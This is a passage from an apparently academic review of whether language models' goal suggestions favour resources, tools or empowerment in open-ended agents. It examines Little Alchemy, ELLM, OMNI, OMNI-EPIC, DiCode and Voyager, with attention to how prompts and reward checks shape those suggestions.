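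Llama 3.1 70B processes its input in a series of layers, and Pan and colleagues looked for an explanation by searching each layer for features that tracked uncertainty, empowerment or the model's choice. Uncertainty appeared most clearly in layer 2 and the choice in layer 1, but empowerment only in layer 72. They suggest that the model decides before it has taken account of how useful an element is. But the model doesn't produce an answer until after its last layer, so later layers could still change an early choice. Switching off the empowerment feature weakened the model's preference for empowering elements, so that information had some effect on its choices.

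DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning, and one example shows how a specific goal can compete with general usefulness. After 200 attempts, the model had 48 elements. It considered several combinations with "continent", which the researchers regarded as an empowering element, but then combined "city" with "water" to try to make a port or a harbour.

### Whether o1 had seen the recipes

Little Alchemy 2 came out in 2017, and by 2021 people had downloaded it more than ten million times. Players have posted its recipes online, so a language model's training data could easily include them. Pan and colleagues used the real names of the elements and did not test whether the models already knew the recipes.

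About two thirds of o1's attempts produced nothing new. If it had known every recipe, nearly every attempt would have produced something new, so it remembered some of them at most. Partial memory could still raise its total considerably. It could also raise its empowerment weight, because versatile ingredients appear in more recipes and so are easier to remember. GPT-4o had probably seen many of the same pages but did much worse, so exposure alone is not enough. Longer reasoning may help a model recall what it has seen or work out what ought to combine, but the scores don't show which.

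Replacing the names with invented ones would prevent o1 from relying on memory, but it would also prevent o1 from using common sense, as it did with people. A better test would keep familiar names and use new recipes that still make sense. If o1 still found elements at a similar rate, memory would be an unlikely explanation.

### Language models left to themselves

Experiments without a set goal are rarer for language models than for people. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) lists earlier agents in simulated worlds that worked from instructions, assigned identities or community objectives. An agent assigned the identity of a blacksmith will probably seek iron, but mainly because of that role.

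Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, came closer to giving models a free choice. He told six models from four companies that they had no task and could do what they wanted. He ran each model three times, with ten cycles per run, and the model's closing note from each cycle became part of its input for the next. The models could store notes and message a human operator, but could not otherwise act on the outside world.

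The model set itself a project in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on its own thinking in four, and philosophised about its own nature in seven. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 were projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophical. Different models propose different goals, so no single goal prior describes all language models.

Some of the projects were about building capabilities. In one run, o3 set out to build a rich knowledge base, and in another, GPT-5 built a system for managing its knowledge. But notes were the only thing a model could accumulate. The instructions also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, and a knowledge base is a natural response to those instructions. In one Gemini run, the operator told the model that its purpose was to investigate whatever interested it.

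Instructions that set no goal can still influence which goals a model pursues. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a shared simulated world, the standard instructions state that the agents have no set goal, but also include examples such as surviving, competing, fighting and uncovering the world's hidden mechanics. An agent that starts a fight may have taken the idea from this list. The study also includes a condition without this text, where agents get only the rules of the world and the actions available to them. Comparing the goals in the two conditions would show how much the examples matter.

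Open-source models explored little in *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which gave models up to 100 steps in each of three environments with no task and measured how many important places, objects and situations they found. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current agents explore by chance rather than out of curiosity, which in an open-ended setting would require them to decide for themselves what to investigate. If that is right, how a model explores a new environment is better evidence of how it generates text than of what goals it has.

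### What choices reveal about a goal prior

Suppose a Little Alchemy player can make either a human or an alien next. The human leads to 83 further elements and the alien to a UFO. If these are all different, there are 84 possible goals. A player who knows the recipes and is equally likely to have each goal should make the human 83 times out of 84.

If someone makes the human, we can rule out only the UFO as their goal. That leaves 83 possible goals, so we learn about 0.02 bits. If they make the alien, we know their goal exactly, which is about 6.4 bits. The more broadly useful a state is, the less we learn about a person's goal when they reach it.

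The example also shows why a preference for empowerment doesn't imply acquisitive goals. Nearly everyone would make the human even if goals were drawn uniformly. To show that people's goals favour versatile ingredients more than uniform goals do, one would need to calculate how often a player with uniformly drawn goals and ordinary common sense would choose those ingredients, and find that people choose them more often. Neither Brändle and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues made that comparison. Both compared players with random choices, which are very different from sensible choices in pursuit of random goals.

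Players' choices are more informative when an item's usefulness changes. If Crafter's designer let players mine both stone and coal by hand and told them so, players who wanted a wooden pickaxe only as a means would stop making one, while those who liked having tools would continue. Items with no further use provide a similar test without changing the rules. Hafner's expert players made wooden swords less than half as often as wooden pickaxes, and the same comparison among people with no objective would help show how much they value tools for their own sake. Swords help in fights, so this would work best in a version without monsters.

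Researchers need to take similar care when they turn recorded play into training goals. Suppose a player wants to wall off a cave for the night. The player collects wood, places a table, makes a wooden pickaxe, collects stone and places the stone across the entrance. Three of these five achievements involve collecting or toolmaking, although the player's only aim was to sleep safely. An agent trained on all five as separate goals would get a reward just for making the pickaxe, which the player wanted only for mining the stone.

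## Goals suggested step by step: ELLM

In ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), Du and colleagues have a language model suggest what an agent should do next, and they reward the agent for doing it. The agent gets no other reward during this first stage, called pretraining, so anything it learns to value comes from the suggestions, the game and the way a program checks its success.

### From a description of the scene to a reward

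In Crafter, each step of training goes as follows.

1. A program describes the scene in words. It names each kind of object in view (but not how many there are), the player's possessions and any unmet need, such as hunger.
2. The program adds the description to a prompt containing eight valid verbs (sleep, eat, attack, chop, drink, place, make and mine), two worked examples and the question "What do you do?" Codex, an OpenAI language model for programming, replies with suggestions such as "chop tree".
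3. The program removes any suggestion the agent has already achieved in this episode.
4. The agent acts, and the program describes the action in the same verb-and-noun form.
5. The program compares that description with the remaining suggestions and calculates a reward.
6. The agent updates its value estimates using deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each possible action.

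For the comparison, a smaller language model turns each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings point in similar directions. If c is the description of what the agent did, g is a suggestion and E gives the vector of a phrase, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

sim(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖).

With k suggestions, the reward is

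r = max over i = 1, …, k of sim(c, gᵢ), if this exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise.

An action that matches several suggestions therefore earns only one reward, of at most 1.

Removing achieved goals was essential because agents otherwise kept repeating a few easy ones. Removal also limits the effect of how often the model suggests a goal. If Codex suggests drinking water 500 times in an episode and placing a table five times, the agent can still earn only one reward for each. A frequently suggested goal has an advantage only because it is more likely to be on the list when the agent happens to achieve it.

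### With and without the goals as an input

Du and colleagues trained two versions of the agent with the same rewards. Both receive an image of the game and the description of the scene, but only one also receives the list of suggestions, encoded as a single vector.

The version that never sees the list is a direct example of a value function averaged over goals, here the ones Codex suggests in each situation. For example, an agent beside a lake may or may not have drunk already, and unless the description gives a clue, such as thirst, the value estimate has to cover both cases. The version that sees the list can tell these cases apart, because drinking disappears from the list once the agent has done it.

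The earlier averages were for an agent with one goal per episode. Here the agent is rewarded for any suggestion it carries out, so rewards add up. If it can carry out four suggestions, one in each of its next four steps, with a reward of 1 for each and γ = 0.99, its return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 = 3.94. With only one of those goals, picked at random, its average return would be about 0.99.

These learned values did not last when Du and colleagues later trained the same agents on specific tasks in Crafter. The agents often unlearned useful behaviour, even moving around. Du and colleagues think the rewards in the two stages differed too much in size and frequency. They got better results by training a new agent and letting the old one choose half of the new agent's exploratory actions. The Crafter results therefore show what ELLM agents do, but not how highly they rate a state such as holding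 a pickaxe.

### Results in Crafter, and a uniform prior with nonsense in it

Du and colleagues replaced Crafter's all-purpose action with combinations of verbs and nouns, giving 260 possible actions, many of them absurd. They also made fights easier and reduced the materials needed to build a table.

ELLM agents unlocked about six achievements per episode, while three methods that rewarded only novelty each unlocked fewer than three. An "oracle" that rewarded every sensible goal suited to the situation unlocked nine. In later tests on seven specific tasks, only ELLM had some success on every one.

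One of the novelty methods was the oracle with the nonsensical goals put back in. Adding those goals cut the number of achievements from nine to fewer than three, so much of ELLM's lead may come from leaving most of them out. The oracle is the fairer comparison for judging Codex's preferences among sensible goals, because it treats all of those goals alike. ELLM did worse than the oracle. Part of that loss may come from ELLM's less exact reward, but there is no sign in the results that favouring the goals Codex preferred was better for exploration than treating all sensible goals equally.

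The Uniform baseline draws from every expressible goal, including 133 phrases that combine one of seven verbs with one of 19 nouns. Only 21 of them correspond to Crafter achievements. (The other achievement, waking up, needs only "sleep".)

The nonsensical goals do more than dilute the value gaps, because the agent can achieve some of them. Du and colleagues counted such a goal as achieved if the agent tried it in front of the right object, so an agent facing a furnace could earn a reward for "drink furnace". It could also earn one for trying to eat, attack, chop or mine the furnace. Only two sensible goals, the iron pickaxe and the iron sword, need a furnace nearby, so under this uniform prior a furnace looks useful mostly because of the five nonsensical ones. The same goes for other objects, so the prior favours places with many different things in view.

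### Immediate actions and the missing pickaxe

In ELLM, 64.9% of Codex's suggestions were sensible, suited to the situation and possible in the game. Typical ones were chopping a tree, attacking a skeleton and placing a plant, which the player can do at once with whatever is in front of it. ELLM agents usually learned to place tables and attack cows but not to make wooden swords.

Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which ten of Crafter's 22 achievements require. Du and colleagues attribute such errors largely to missing knowledge of the game. The prompt may also have contributed, so Codex might have left out the pickaxe even if it had known the recipe. Its instructions were to base suggestions on what the player sees and carries, which would not include a pickaxe the player has yet to make, and none of the example answers used "make" or "mine".

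Agents should still have learned to value a pickaxe from the goal of mining stone, but the program rewarded them for trying to mine without one, as long as they were facing the stone. Rewards for actions that did not suit the situation made up only about 1% of the total, but this one removed a reason to make a pickaxe.

Errors in checking whether a goal was achieved can also favour goals about resources. In another test, Du and colleagues replaced the program's exact descriptions of actions with those of a model trained on 847 human-written and 900 synthetic descriptions. Agents did somewhat worse and often earned rewards for goals they hadn't achieved, especially when two goals shared a word such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". Because these words occur in goals about resources, such goals can be rewarded more often even if they aren't suggested more often.

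### How much came from the prompt

The two worked examples in the prompt contain seven actions: eating a plant, chopping a tree, attacking a skeleton, drinking water, chopping grass, attacking a cow and placing a plant. Codex suggested all seven. Across training it suggested 51 different actions, 15 of which were good, so almost half of the good ones (7 of 15) were already in the prompt. Agents earned rewards for ten different good actions, six of which were in the prompt. These figures count each action once, so they do not show how often each was suggested or rewarded.

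Du and colleagues also tried a prompt with only two example actions and a longer set of instructions, including to use knowledge of Minecraft and to prioritise things the agent had not done before.

| Kind of action | Suggested, original prompt | Rewarded, original prompt | Suggested, changed prompt | Rewarded, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Against common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
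| Wrong for the situation | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Impossible in Crafter | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

The share of good suggestions fell by nearly half, yet the agents explored about as well as before. One reason may be that impossible suggestions, such as making a path, never earn a reward and so have little effect on learning. But suggestions that defy common sense, such as attacking a plant, earn rewards when the object is present, and their share among rewarded goals was roughly double their share among suggested goals, or more. Counting a model's suggestions is therefore a poor way to tell which goals an agent learns from.

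### Tidying a house

ELLM's other test uses the Housekeep simulator, which has no tech tree. A robot has to tidy a house without being told which objects to move. Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) introduced the simulator in *Housekeep* and had 372 people judge where 1,799 objects in 268 categories belong. A place counts as correct for an object if more than half of the people who judged that object chose it.

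Du and colleagues used four rooms with five misplaced objects each. They asked a version of GPT-3 whether to store a given object in a given place, and accepted that placement as a goal if "yes" was more likely than "no". The robot could earn rewards for picking up a misplaced object and for putting it in an accepted place.

The model rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table. During pretraining, ELLM robots tidied more successfully than the others in three of the four rooms, and their leads were largest in the two rooms where the model accepted the highest share of right places.

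Sensible goals here have little to do with acquiring objects. The robot picks things up only to put them down elsewhere, and it can hold just one object at a time, so holding a lamp helps with putting the lamp away but hinders every other task. The questions were all about storage, so the experiment tests whether the model could identify where objects belong. It gave the model no opportunity to propose gathering anything, and it doesn't show whether the model would propose tidying on its own.

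### Goals that depend on the current state

ELLM's suggestions change with the scene, so they could reward broadly useful states more directly than a fixed list of goals does. An agent can collect more rewards in states where it can carry out many suggestions. It might therefore learn to seek out those states, even though no suggestion mentions power or resources.

This effect has limits. A meadow with a tree, a lake, a cow and a plant may offer four rewards, but once the agent has collected them, an identical meadow offers none. A well-equipped agent has also used up many goals getting its equipment. And because the descriptions cover only what is in view, Codex is unlikely to suggest mining a diamond until one appears, even if the agent already has the iron pickaxe that helps with it. The agent can learn the pickaxe's value before then only if it sometimes goes on to find a diamond.

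Suggesting goals that match each player's abilities can even give a poorly equipped player a higher average value than a well-equipped one. Suppose the four possible goals are chopping a tree, drinking water, mining iron and mining a diamond. Their values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 for a player with every pickaxe, and 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0 for a player without tools. If each goal is equally likely, the equipped player averages 0.725 and the other 0.45. If a proposer instead gives the equipped player only the two mining goals and the other player only the two easy ones, the equipped player's average falls to 0.55 and the other's rises to 0.9.

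In general, let q(g | a) be the probability of goal g in state a, with d(g) the per-goal gap as before. The difference between the average values of a and b is then

the sum of q(g | b) × d(g) + the sum of (q(g | a) − q(g | b)) × V(a, g).

The first sum compares the two states on the same goals, and the second measures the effect of giving them different goals. In the example, the sums are 0 and −0.35. Finding out whether equipment is useful therefore requires testing both players on the same goals, even if they trained on different ones.

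Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024), in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, tested how much their successor to ELLM depends on information about the player's state. Their agent practises in a learned model of the game, where it earns extra rewards for following a language model's suggestions. When they withheld all information about the player from the language model, the agent did much worse in Crafter, though it still beat some recent methods that used no such suggestions. The language model still had information about the type of game, so many of its suggestions were reasonable at some point in an episode.

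### What later systems changed

Later systems mostly give the language model more information about the game or the agent and push it harder towards the tech tree. Liu and colleagues asked for the five goals that would best advance exploration, and gave an example answer that included collecting wood, placing a table and collecting stone. GPT-4 proposed more ambitious goals than the older GPT-3.5. About 38% of its goals were new ones that the player was ready for, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, but 39% did not suit the situation, compared with 21%. After five million steps, agents had nearly the same score with either model (38.1 and 37.6). Crafter's score is a kind of average of the success rates on all 22 achievements that gives more credit for progress on the rare ones. These agents also received the game's own rewards, so they had a reason to make tools whatever the language model suggested.

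In *AdaRefiner*, Zhang and Lu (2023) added a second, smaller language model that reports on the agent's progress, including how closely its recent actions match earlier suggestions. They judged 83.8% of the resulting guidance reasonable. Their agents made iron tools but never collected a diamond.

Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the knowledge of recipes that Codex seemed to lack by having a language model extract a graph of prerequisites from Crafter's paper and part of its code. One model then proposes plans using the graph, another criticises them and a third revises them. If such a system proposes a wooden pickaxe, that shows it can follow a recipe, but not that it would favour tools without one.

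A newer model alone does not seem to be enough. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran ELLM in Craftax-Classic with DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024. ELLM scored 28.4 and a standard learner without suggestions scored 24.8, and neither got as far as making iron tools. However, to save time and money, they asked for suggestions only every 200 steps, so many must have been for scenes the agent had already left.

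Their own method, in which a language model writes a program that chooses and ranks goals, scored 33.8 and did reach diamonds. The instructions for writing that program list all 22 achievements and call for a tool-crafting tree and a plan for collecting resources, so much of the resulting emphasis on tools comes from the researchers.

A language model can also check whether the agent has reached its goals. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), which uses a text-based environment, a language model generates the goals, describes what the agent achieved and supplies the reward functions. Any of these three steps could then introduce a preference for resources.

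The newest of these systems trains the goal proposer itself. In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used two million examples of preferred and rejected goals to train a small model that reads images and text. The preferred goals came from programs written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.7, and many of the rejected ones suited an earlier or later moment in the same episode. This training raised the agent's score from 26.7 to 34.9.

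It also shifted the goal prior towards the end of the tech tree. When choosing examples, the researchers gave rare goals up to four times the weight of common ones. They also started some episodes with an iron pickaxe in the player's inventory. Those episodes supplied less than 1% of the recorded observations but about three quarters of those that included a diamond. The way the researchers collected and selected examples therefore affects a good deal how often the trained model proposes diamonds.

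## Filtering tasks by what people find interesting: OMNI

ELLM prompts a language model to suggest what the agent should do next in its current scene. OMNI, built by Zhang and colleagues, instead starts with a long list of tasks and uses a language model to remove the boring ones. People write a great deal about what they find interesting, so a model trained on their writing may have learned what interests them. In Crafter, the tasks removed as boring are repeats, such as collecting more of a material the agent can already collect. This filtering favors new skills over larger quantities of material, although much of that preference comes from OMNI's designers.

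### Learning progress

OMNI first looks for tasks with high *learning progress*, which is the recent change, up or down, in the agent's success rate on a task. Learning progress is near zero both for tasks the agent has mastered and for tasks it always fails, so favouring high learning progress makes the agent practise tasks it is just beginning to learn. Learnability, by contrast, is highest for a task that depends on a coin toss, even though the agent can't get better at it.

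The calculation has four steps.

1. The program regularly tests the agent on every task. If the agent succeeds at rate t and a player acting at random succeeds at rate r, the adjusted rate is (t − r)/(1 − r), which removes the effect of luck.
2. The program keeps a running average, p_recent, made up of 10% of the newest adjusted rate and 90% of the old average. A second running average, p_gradual, follows the first in the same way and so lags behind it.
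3. A function stretches differences between low success rates: f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)).
4. Learning progress is |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|.

Suppose the two averages for making a stone pickaxe are 20% and 10%. Learning progress is then 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. For a task with averages of 90% and 80%, it is only about 0.015, so the same ten-point rise counts 13 times as much for the harder task. Because learning progress is an absolute value, the agent also gets more practice on tasks it is forgetting. The program then converts learning progress into sampling weights, giving the largest weights to the tasks with the highest learning progress.

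### The judgement of interest

Choosing tasks by learning progress alone can leave an agent stuck on trivial variations. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware, getting a little better at each new arrangement. To avoid this, OMNI sorts the whole list of tasks into interesting and boring ones.

The program starts with the task that has the highest success rate and marks it as interesting. It then tells the language model that the agent can do this task well and asks which of the remaining tasks are boring. It adds the unsorted task with the highest success rate to the interesting set and asks again, repeating this until every task is sorted. Finally, it multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

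If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks had equal learning progress, the interesting ones would get 14% of the practice without the filter. With the filter, each boring task would have 0.001 times the weight of an interesting one, so the interesting tasks would get 15/(15 + 0.09), or 99.4%.

The sorting order also favours small amounts, even before the model judges which tasks are interesting. An agent that has collected two pieces of wood has also collected one, so "collect wood" will normally have a higher success rate than "collect 2 wood" and join the interesting set first. "Collect 2 wood" then looks like a repeat when the model considers it.

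### The test in Crafter

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues built a pool of 1,128 tasks. Fifteen are Crafter achievements, which they call interesting. Another 90 are repeats of those achievements: collecting 2 to 10 units of wood, coal, stone, iron, diamond or water, and placing or making 2 to 5 of something. The other 1,023 stand for tasks far beyond the agent's ability, and the program counts every attempt at them as a failure.

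A uniform prior over this pool puts about 91% of its probability (1,023/1,128) on tasks that cannot succeed, 8% on the repeats, and 1.3% on the 15 interesting tasks.

The researchers trained agents with uniform sampling, with learning progress alone, or with OMNI, which combines learning progress with GPT-3's judgement of which tasks are interesting. Each method had ten runs of 100 million steps. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives the median run.

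| Method | Tasks learned, of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Learning progress accounts for most of the improvement in the total, largely because it stops the agent wasting time on hopeless tasks. The filter then adds another five interesting tasks. The three methods ranked in the same order in a smaller experiment with the original game, including hunger and monsters, though that experiment had only three runs of 30 million steps.

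### New skills against larger stocks

The designers shaped this goal prior before they gave GPT-3 any tasks. They removed the survival tasks because fighting and finding food would add noise to an experiment about crafting. That left six tasks for collecting things, six for making tools and three for placing things. GPT-3 can't have caused the high share of gathering and crafting, because the pool already consisted mostly of such tasks.

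We can still work out how the filter affects the tasks that can succeed. The table assumes equal learning progress, so every task a method keeps is equally likely.

| Kind of task | All 105 tasks | The 15 interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | 57% | 40% |
| Making tools | 29% | 40% |
| Placing | 14% | 20% |
| Any task that requires a wooden pickaxe | 67% | 67% |

Dropping the repeats makes collecting tasks less common and toolmaking tasks more common, and it makes a large stock of materials less useful. Having enough iron for five swords instead of one helps a player make five swords, but it doesn't help them make a single sword. Eight of the 105 tasks require making several iron tools, but none of the 15 that remain do.

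The wooden pickaxe, by contrast, is necessary for two thirds of the tasks both before and after the filter (70 of 105 and ten of 15). If it adds the same amount to the value of every task that requires it, the filter leaves the value gap between having one and not having one unchanged. Learning progress has a much larger effect, because removing the 1,023 impossible tasks, which dilute every value gap, would make this one nearly eleven times as large.

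The filter also did not stop agents from learning to stockpile. Subtracting the medians suggests that OMNI agents learned about 68 of the 90 repeats, compared with about 46 for agents trained on learning progress alone, even though OMNI agents practised the repeats far less. Zhang and colleagues point out that a player often has to complete simpler tasks several times to reach a harder one. An agent that learns to make iron tools has had plenty of practice gathering wood and stone. The agent also receives each task as an unordered set of words, so "collect 5 wood" looks much like "collect wood".

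### How much of the taste is the model's own

To see how well GPT-3 had judged the tasks, Zhang and colleagues wrote an *oracle*, a rule that gives full weight to the 15 interesting tasks and 0.001 to everything else. OMNI agents did nearly as well as agents trained with the oracle. Only one comparison between the two, across Crafter and a second environment, showed a statistically significant difference.

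GPT-3 can evidently tell a new task from a repeat, much as the designers would, but its prompt helped it a great deal. The prompt describes a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible, and it includes three worked examples. Together, they cover all 15 interesting tasks, each with its two-item and three-item versions. Of these 45 tasks, nine are marked boring and 36 interesting. The boring ones are tasks the player can already do and numerical variants of them. GPT-3 only had to extend this pattern to larger numbers.

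A much simpler method did equally well. It grouped tasks by the similarity of their descriptions and treated a task as boring if it fell into the same group as an interesting one. Avoiding repeats in Crafter therefore doesn't require knowing what people find interesting.

GPT-3 did better than the simpler method when the researchers added 105 compound tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. Its answers took into account that someone who can do both parts learns little from doing them together, whereas the simpler method could wrongly count a longer description as a new skill.

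GPT-3's judgements also changed with the prompt. In another test, the researchers added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled the synonyms boring, which would be sensible for a player who understands English. But the agent didn't understand English, so it had to learn each phrase separately. When the researchers explained this in the prompt, GPT-3 labelled the synonyms interesting, and the number of tasks the agent learned rose from 307 to 393, about the same as with the oracle.

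These results don't show which of the 15 tasks GPT-3 favors. The filter only labels tasks as interesting or not, and the oracle treats the 15 alike, so a model that favored iron would get the same score as one that favored water. The oracle also reflects the designers' view of what is interesting, and nobody asked a wider group of people whether they agreed.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares models and people more directly, with 175 people and 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models. In its game, a player repeatedly chooses one of six potions and tries to work out its recipe, which has two or four ingredients.

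People chose the easier potions 61% of the time and repeated their previous choice 54% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose the easy potions more often than people did, and most models repeated their previous choice more often than people did. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse on a surprise test of all the potions, because they had kept making the ones they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose easy potions and repeated its choices about as often as people did, but it spread its choices less evenly over the six potions.

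OMNI's filter is meant to prevent a return to mastered tasks. If most models return to such tasks when they choose their own goals, OMNI's preference for variety may come more from the request for different skills than from a preference learned from human writing. However, the potion game is a small test, and choosing one's own goal differs from sorting a list for someone else.

### Grid rooms and a kitchen

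Zhang and colleagues also tested OMNI in two environments without a tech tree. BabyAI is a grid of small rooms that contain keys, balls, boxes and doors. A task is a sequence of one to five instructions, of which there are four kinds: go to something, pick something up, open a door, or put one thing next to another. There are therefore 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 tasks, and 75% of uniform draws are sequences of five instructions. Agents learned one task under uniform sampling, four with learning progress and eight with OMNI.

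GPT-4 filtered the tasks here, and its instructions again described recombining familiar actions as boring. A key is the only possession that opens up new possibilities, because it gives access to things behind a locked door of the same colour. However, no task depends on having a supply of keys.

The second environment, AI2-THOR, is a realistic simulated kitchen. GPT-4 had no list of tasks to filter there, so it invented tasks based on what the agent could and could not yet do. In one published example, the agent can find an apple, a knife and a potato but fails to pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 suggests slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. These tasks involve navigating and handling objects. Even picking up the knife is acquisition only in a weak sense, since the kitchen already contains everything the agent might need.

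GPT-4 also wrote the conditions for checking success. For slicing the potato, the agent must see the potato and then the knife, and the potato must end up sliced. The check does not require the agent to hold the knife, so holding it may be less useful than the task's wording suggests.

After a million steps, agents had learned no tasks with uniform sampling, two with learning progress and 13 with OMNI. A task now counted as learned if the agent succeeded at it more than 60% of the time. Each method was scored only on the tasks it had drawn, so the counts cover different tasks. The other two methods drew random chains of up to ten conditions, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread, so some of OMNI's lead must come from proposing easier tasks.

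### OMNI-EPIC and its invented worlds

A kitchen still limits the tasks a model can propose, so *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has language models write the surroundings as well. The system keeps an archive of earlier tasks, both learned and failed. It picks one at random, retrieves similar ones and asks a model for a new task that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. A model then writes the program for a simulated world, including the rewards and a test of success. Next, the system asks a model to compare the new task with similar ones in the archive, and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on it.

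To show the variety of tasks, Faldor and colleagues ran the system for 200 rounds without training any robots, assuming that every task could be learned. The tasks formed clusters: kicking a ball into a goal, pushing or delivering objects to a target, fetching objects, and crossing moving platforms or rough ground.

They describe 14 of these tasks in full. Five involve kicking balls at goals or targets, and two involve pushing balls or other moving objects into goals. In another five, the robot has to bring something or someone to the right place, for example by serving tables in a restaurant or rescuing a person from a building. The last two are dodging balls and jumping over gaps. They picked these examples for variety, so the proportions are weak evidence about the full set. Still, none of the 14 requires the robot to stockpile anything or make a tool for later use.

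The task closest to gathering is cleaning up a construction site, where the robot has to sort 15 pieces of brick, metal and wood into bins. None of its six actions grips anything, so the program counts a piece as picked up once the robot touches it. Each touch earns 1 point, each piece in the right bin earns 10, and finishing the job earns 100. Apart from penalties for collisions, only 15 of the 265 available points are for picking things up. Being upright is more broadly useful in these worlds than having bricks, because many of the tasks end if the robot tips over.

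Faldor and colleagues also did five shorter runs with training. In the run they describe in most detail, robots learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the filter rejected one as uninteresting. After a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks with platforms left out the boxes. A robot's failures therefore affect which goals come next, and here they moved the goals away from handling objects. The success tests were also not always right. In a study with 50 people, human judgements matched the program's 72.7% of the time.

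When the researchers removed both the request for interesting tasks and the later filter, the tasks covered a smaller range, as measured by the similarity of their descriptions and code. But OMNI-EPIC can't show how a wider range of goals affects an agent's average values, because it trains a separate robot for each task. A new robot starts from the network of one that learned a similar task, but then has only one goal.

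### Later systems

In some later systems, "interesting" describes choices that the designers have already narrowed down. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) shows a model videos of agents fighting and asks it to choose the next interesting task. Every option is a battle on some map at some difficulty, and the prompt tells the model to choose a harder battle or a new map if the agents win often, for example more than 70% of the time. In *SENSEI* (2025), where a model's judgement of images guides a robot's exploration, the researchers wrote an oracle for a simulated desk. It counts moving objects, an open drawer and stacked blocks as interesting. These cover roughly the tasks the environment already contained.

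To estimate learning progress, OMNI has to test the agent on every task, which becomes impractical for a very long list. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), an agent built on a language model instead learns to predict its own progress, even on goals it has never seen.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a different weakness in methods like OMNI, which judge each task by itself and ignore how practising one task helps with others. In a game like Crafter, the main reason to learn to make a pickaxe is that it helps with other tasks.

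In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) asked a language model directly for useful practice tasks. In their system, DiCode, the model writes new versions of Craftax, choosing which achievements the agent should aim for, what it starts with, what surrounds it and how strong the monsters are. They instructed it to write tasks that remove bottlenecks in the full game, which favours whatever helps a player survive and go deeper.

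The system starts from four tasks written in advance: collecting coal (gathering), making a wooden pickaxe (crafting), defeating a zombie (combat), and eating, drinking and sleeping (survival). The model's own tasks then become more demanding. In an early one, the agent makes iron armour with the workstations already built, and in a much later one, it goes down to the second floor of the dungeon.

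After two billion steps, agents trained with DiCode made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best of the other methods. They also reached the second floor in 32% of episodes, compared with 9%. Armour is useful for many later goals because it keeps the player alive long enough to attempt them.

However, the choice of goals explains little of this success. When Mitsides and colleagues let the model choose the goals but not the equipment, surroundings or rules, the average score fell from 48.6 to 42.8, close to the 41.6 from ordinary training without a model. The agents also kept earning the game's own rewards and spent a fifth of their training in the unmodified game, so the model's goals were never their only reason to gather or make things.

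An agent that starts with equipment has one less reason to make it, as in MineDojo's combat tasks, but it can also learn what the equipment is for. An agent that starts with an iron pickaxe can go straight to mining diamonds, and so may learn the pickaxe's value long before it can make one.

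## Voyager's curriculum and later agents trained on model-written tasks

Voyager is an agent that mines, crafts, smelts and fights in Minecraft. A language model picks these tasks one at a time, but Voyager's designers ask for tasks of this kind and rule out many others in the prompt, which they published in full. Voyager's tasks are therefore not good evidence that language models favour acquisition.

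### How Voyager works

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, used GPT-4 both to choose the tasks and to write the programs that carry them out.

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the player's situation and lists of the tasks completed and failed so far. It proposes one new task, such as crafting a stone pickaxe.
2. A search finds the five most relevant programs in a library of skills that Voyager has already written.
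3. GPT-4 writes a new program for the task, which can call the older ones, and runs it in the game.
4. A second copy of GPT-4, the critic, judges from the player's state whether the task has succeeded. If it hasn't, GPT-4 revises the program with the help of the critic's advice, any error messages and reports from the game, such as how many iron ingots are missing.
5. A successful program goes into the library. After four unsuccessful rounds, the task goes onto the list of failures and GPT-4 proposes another.

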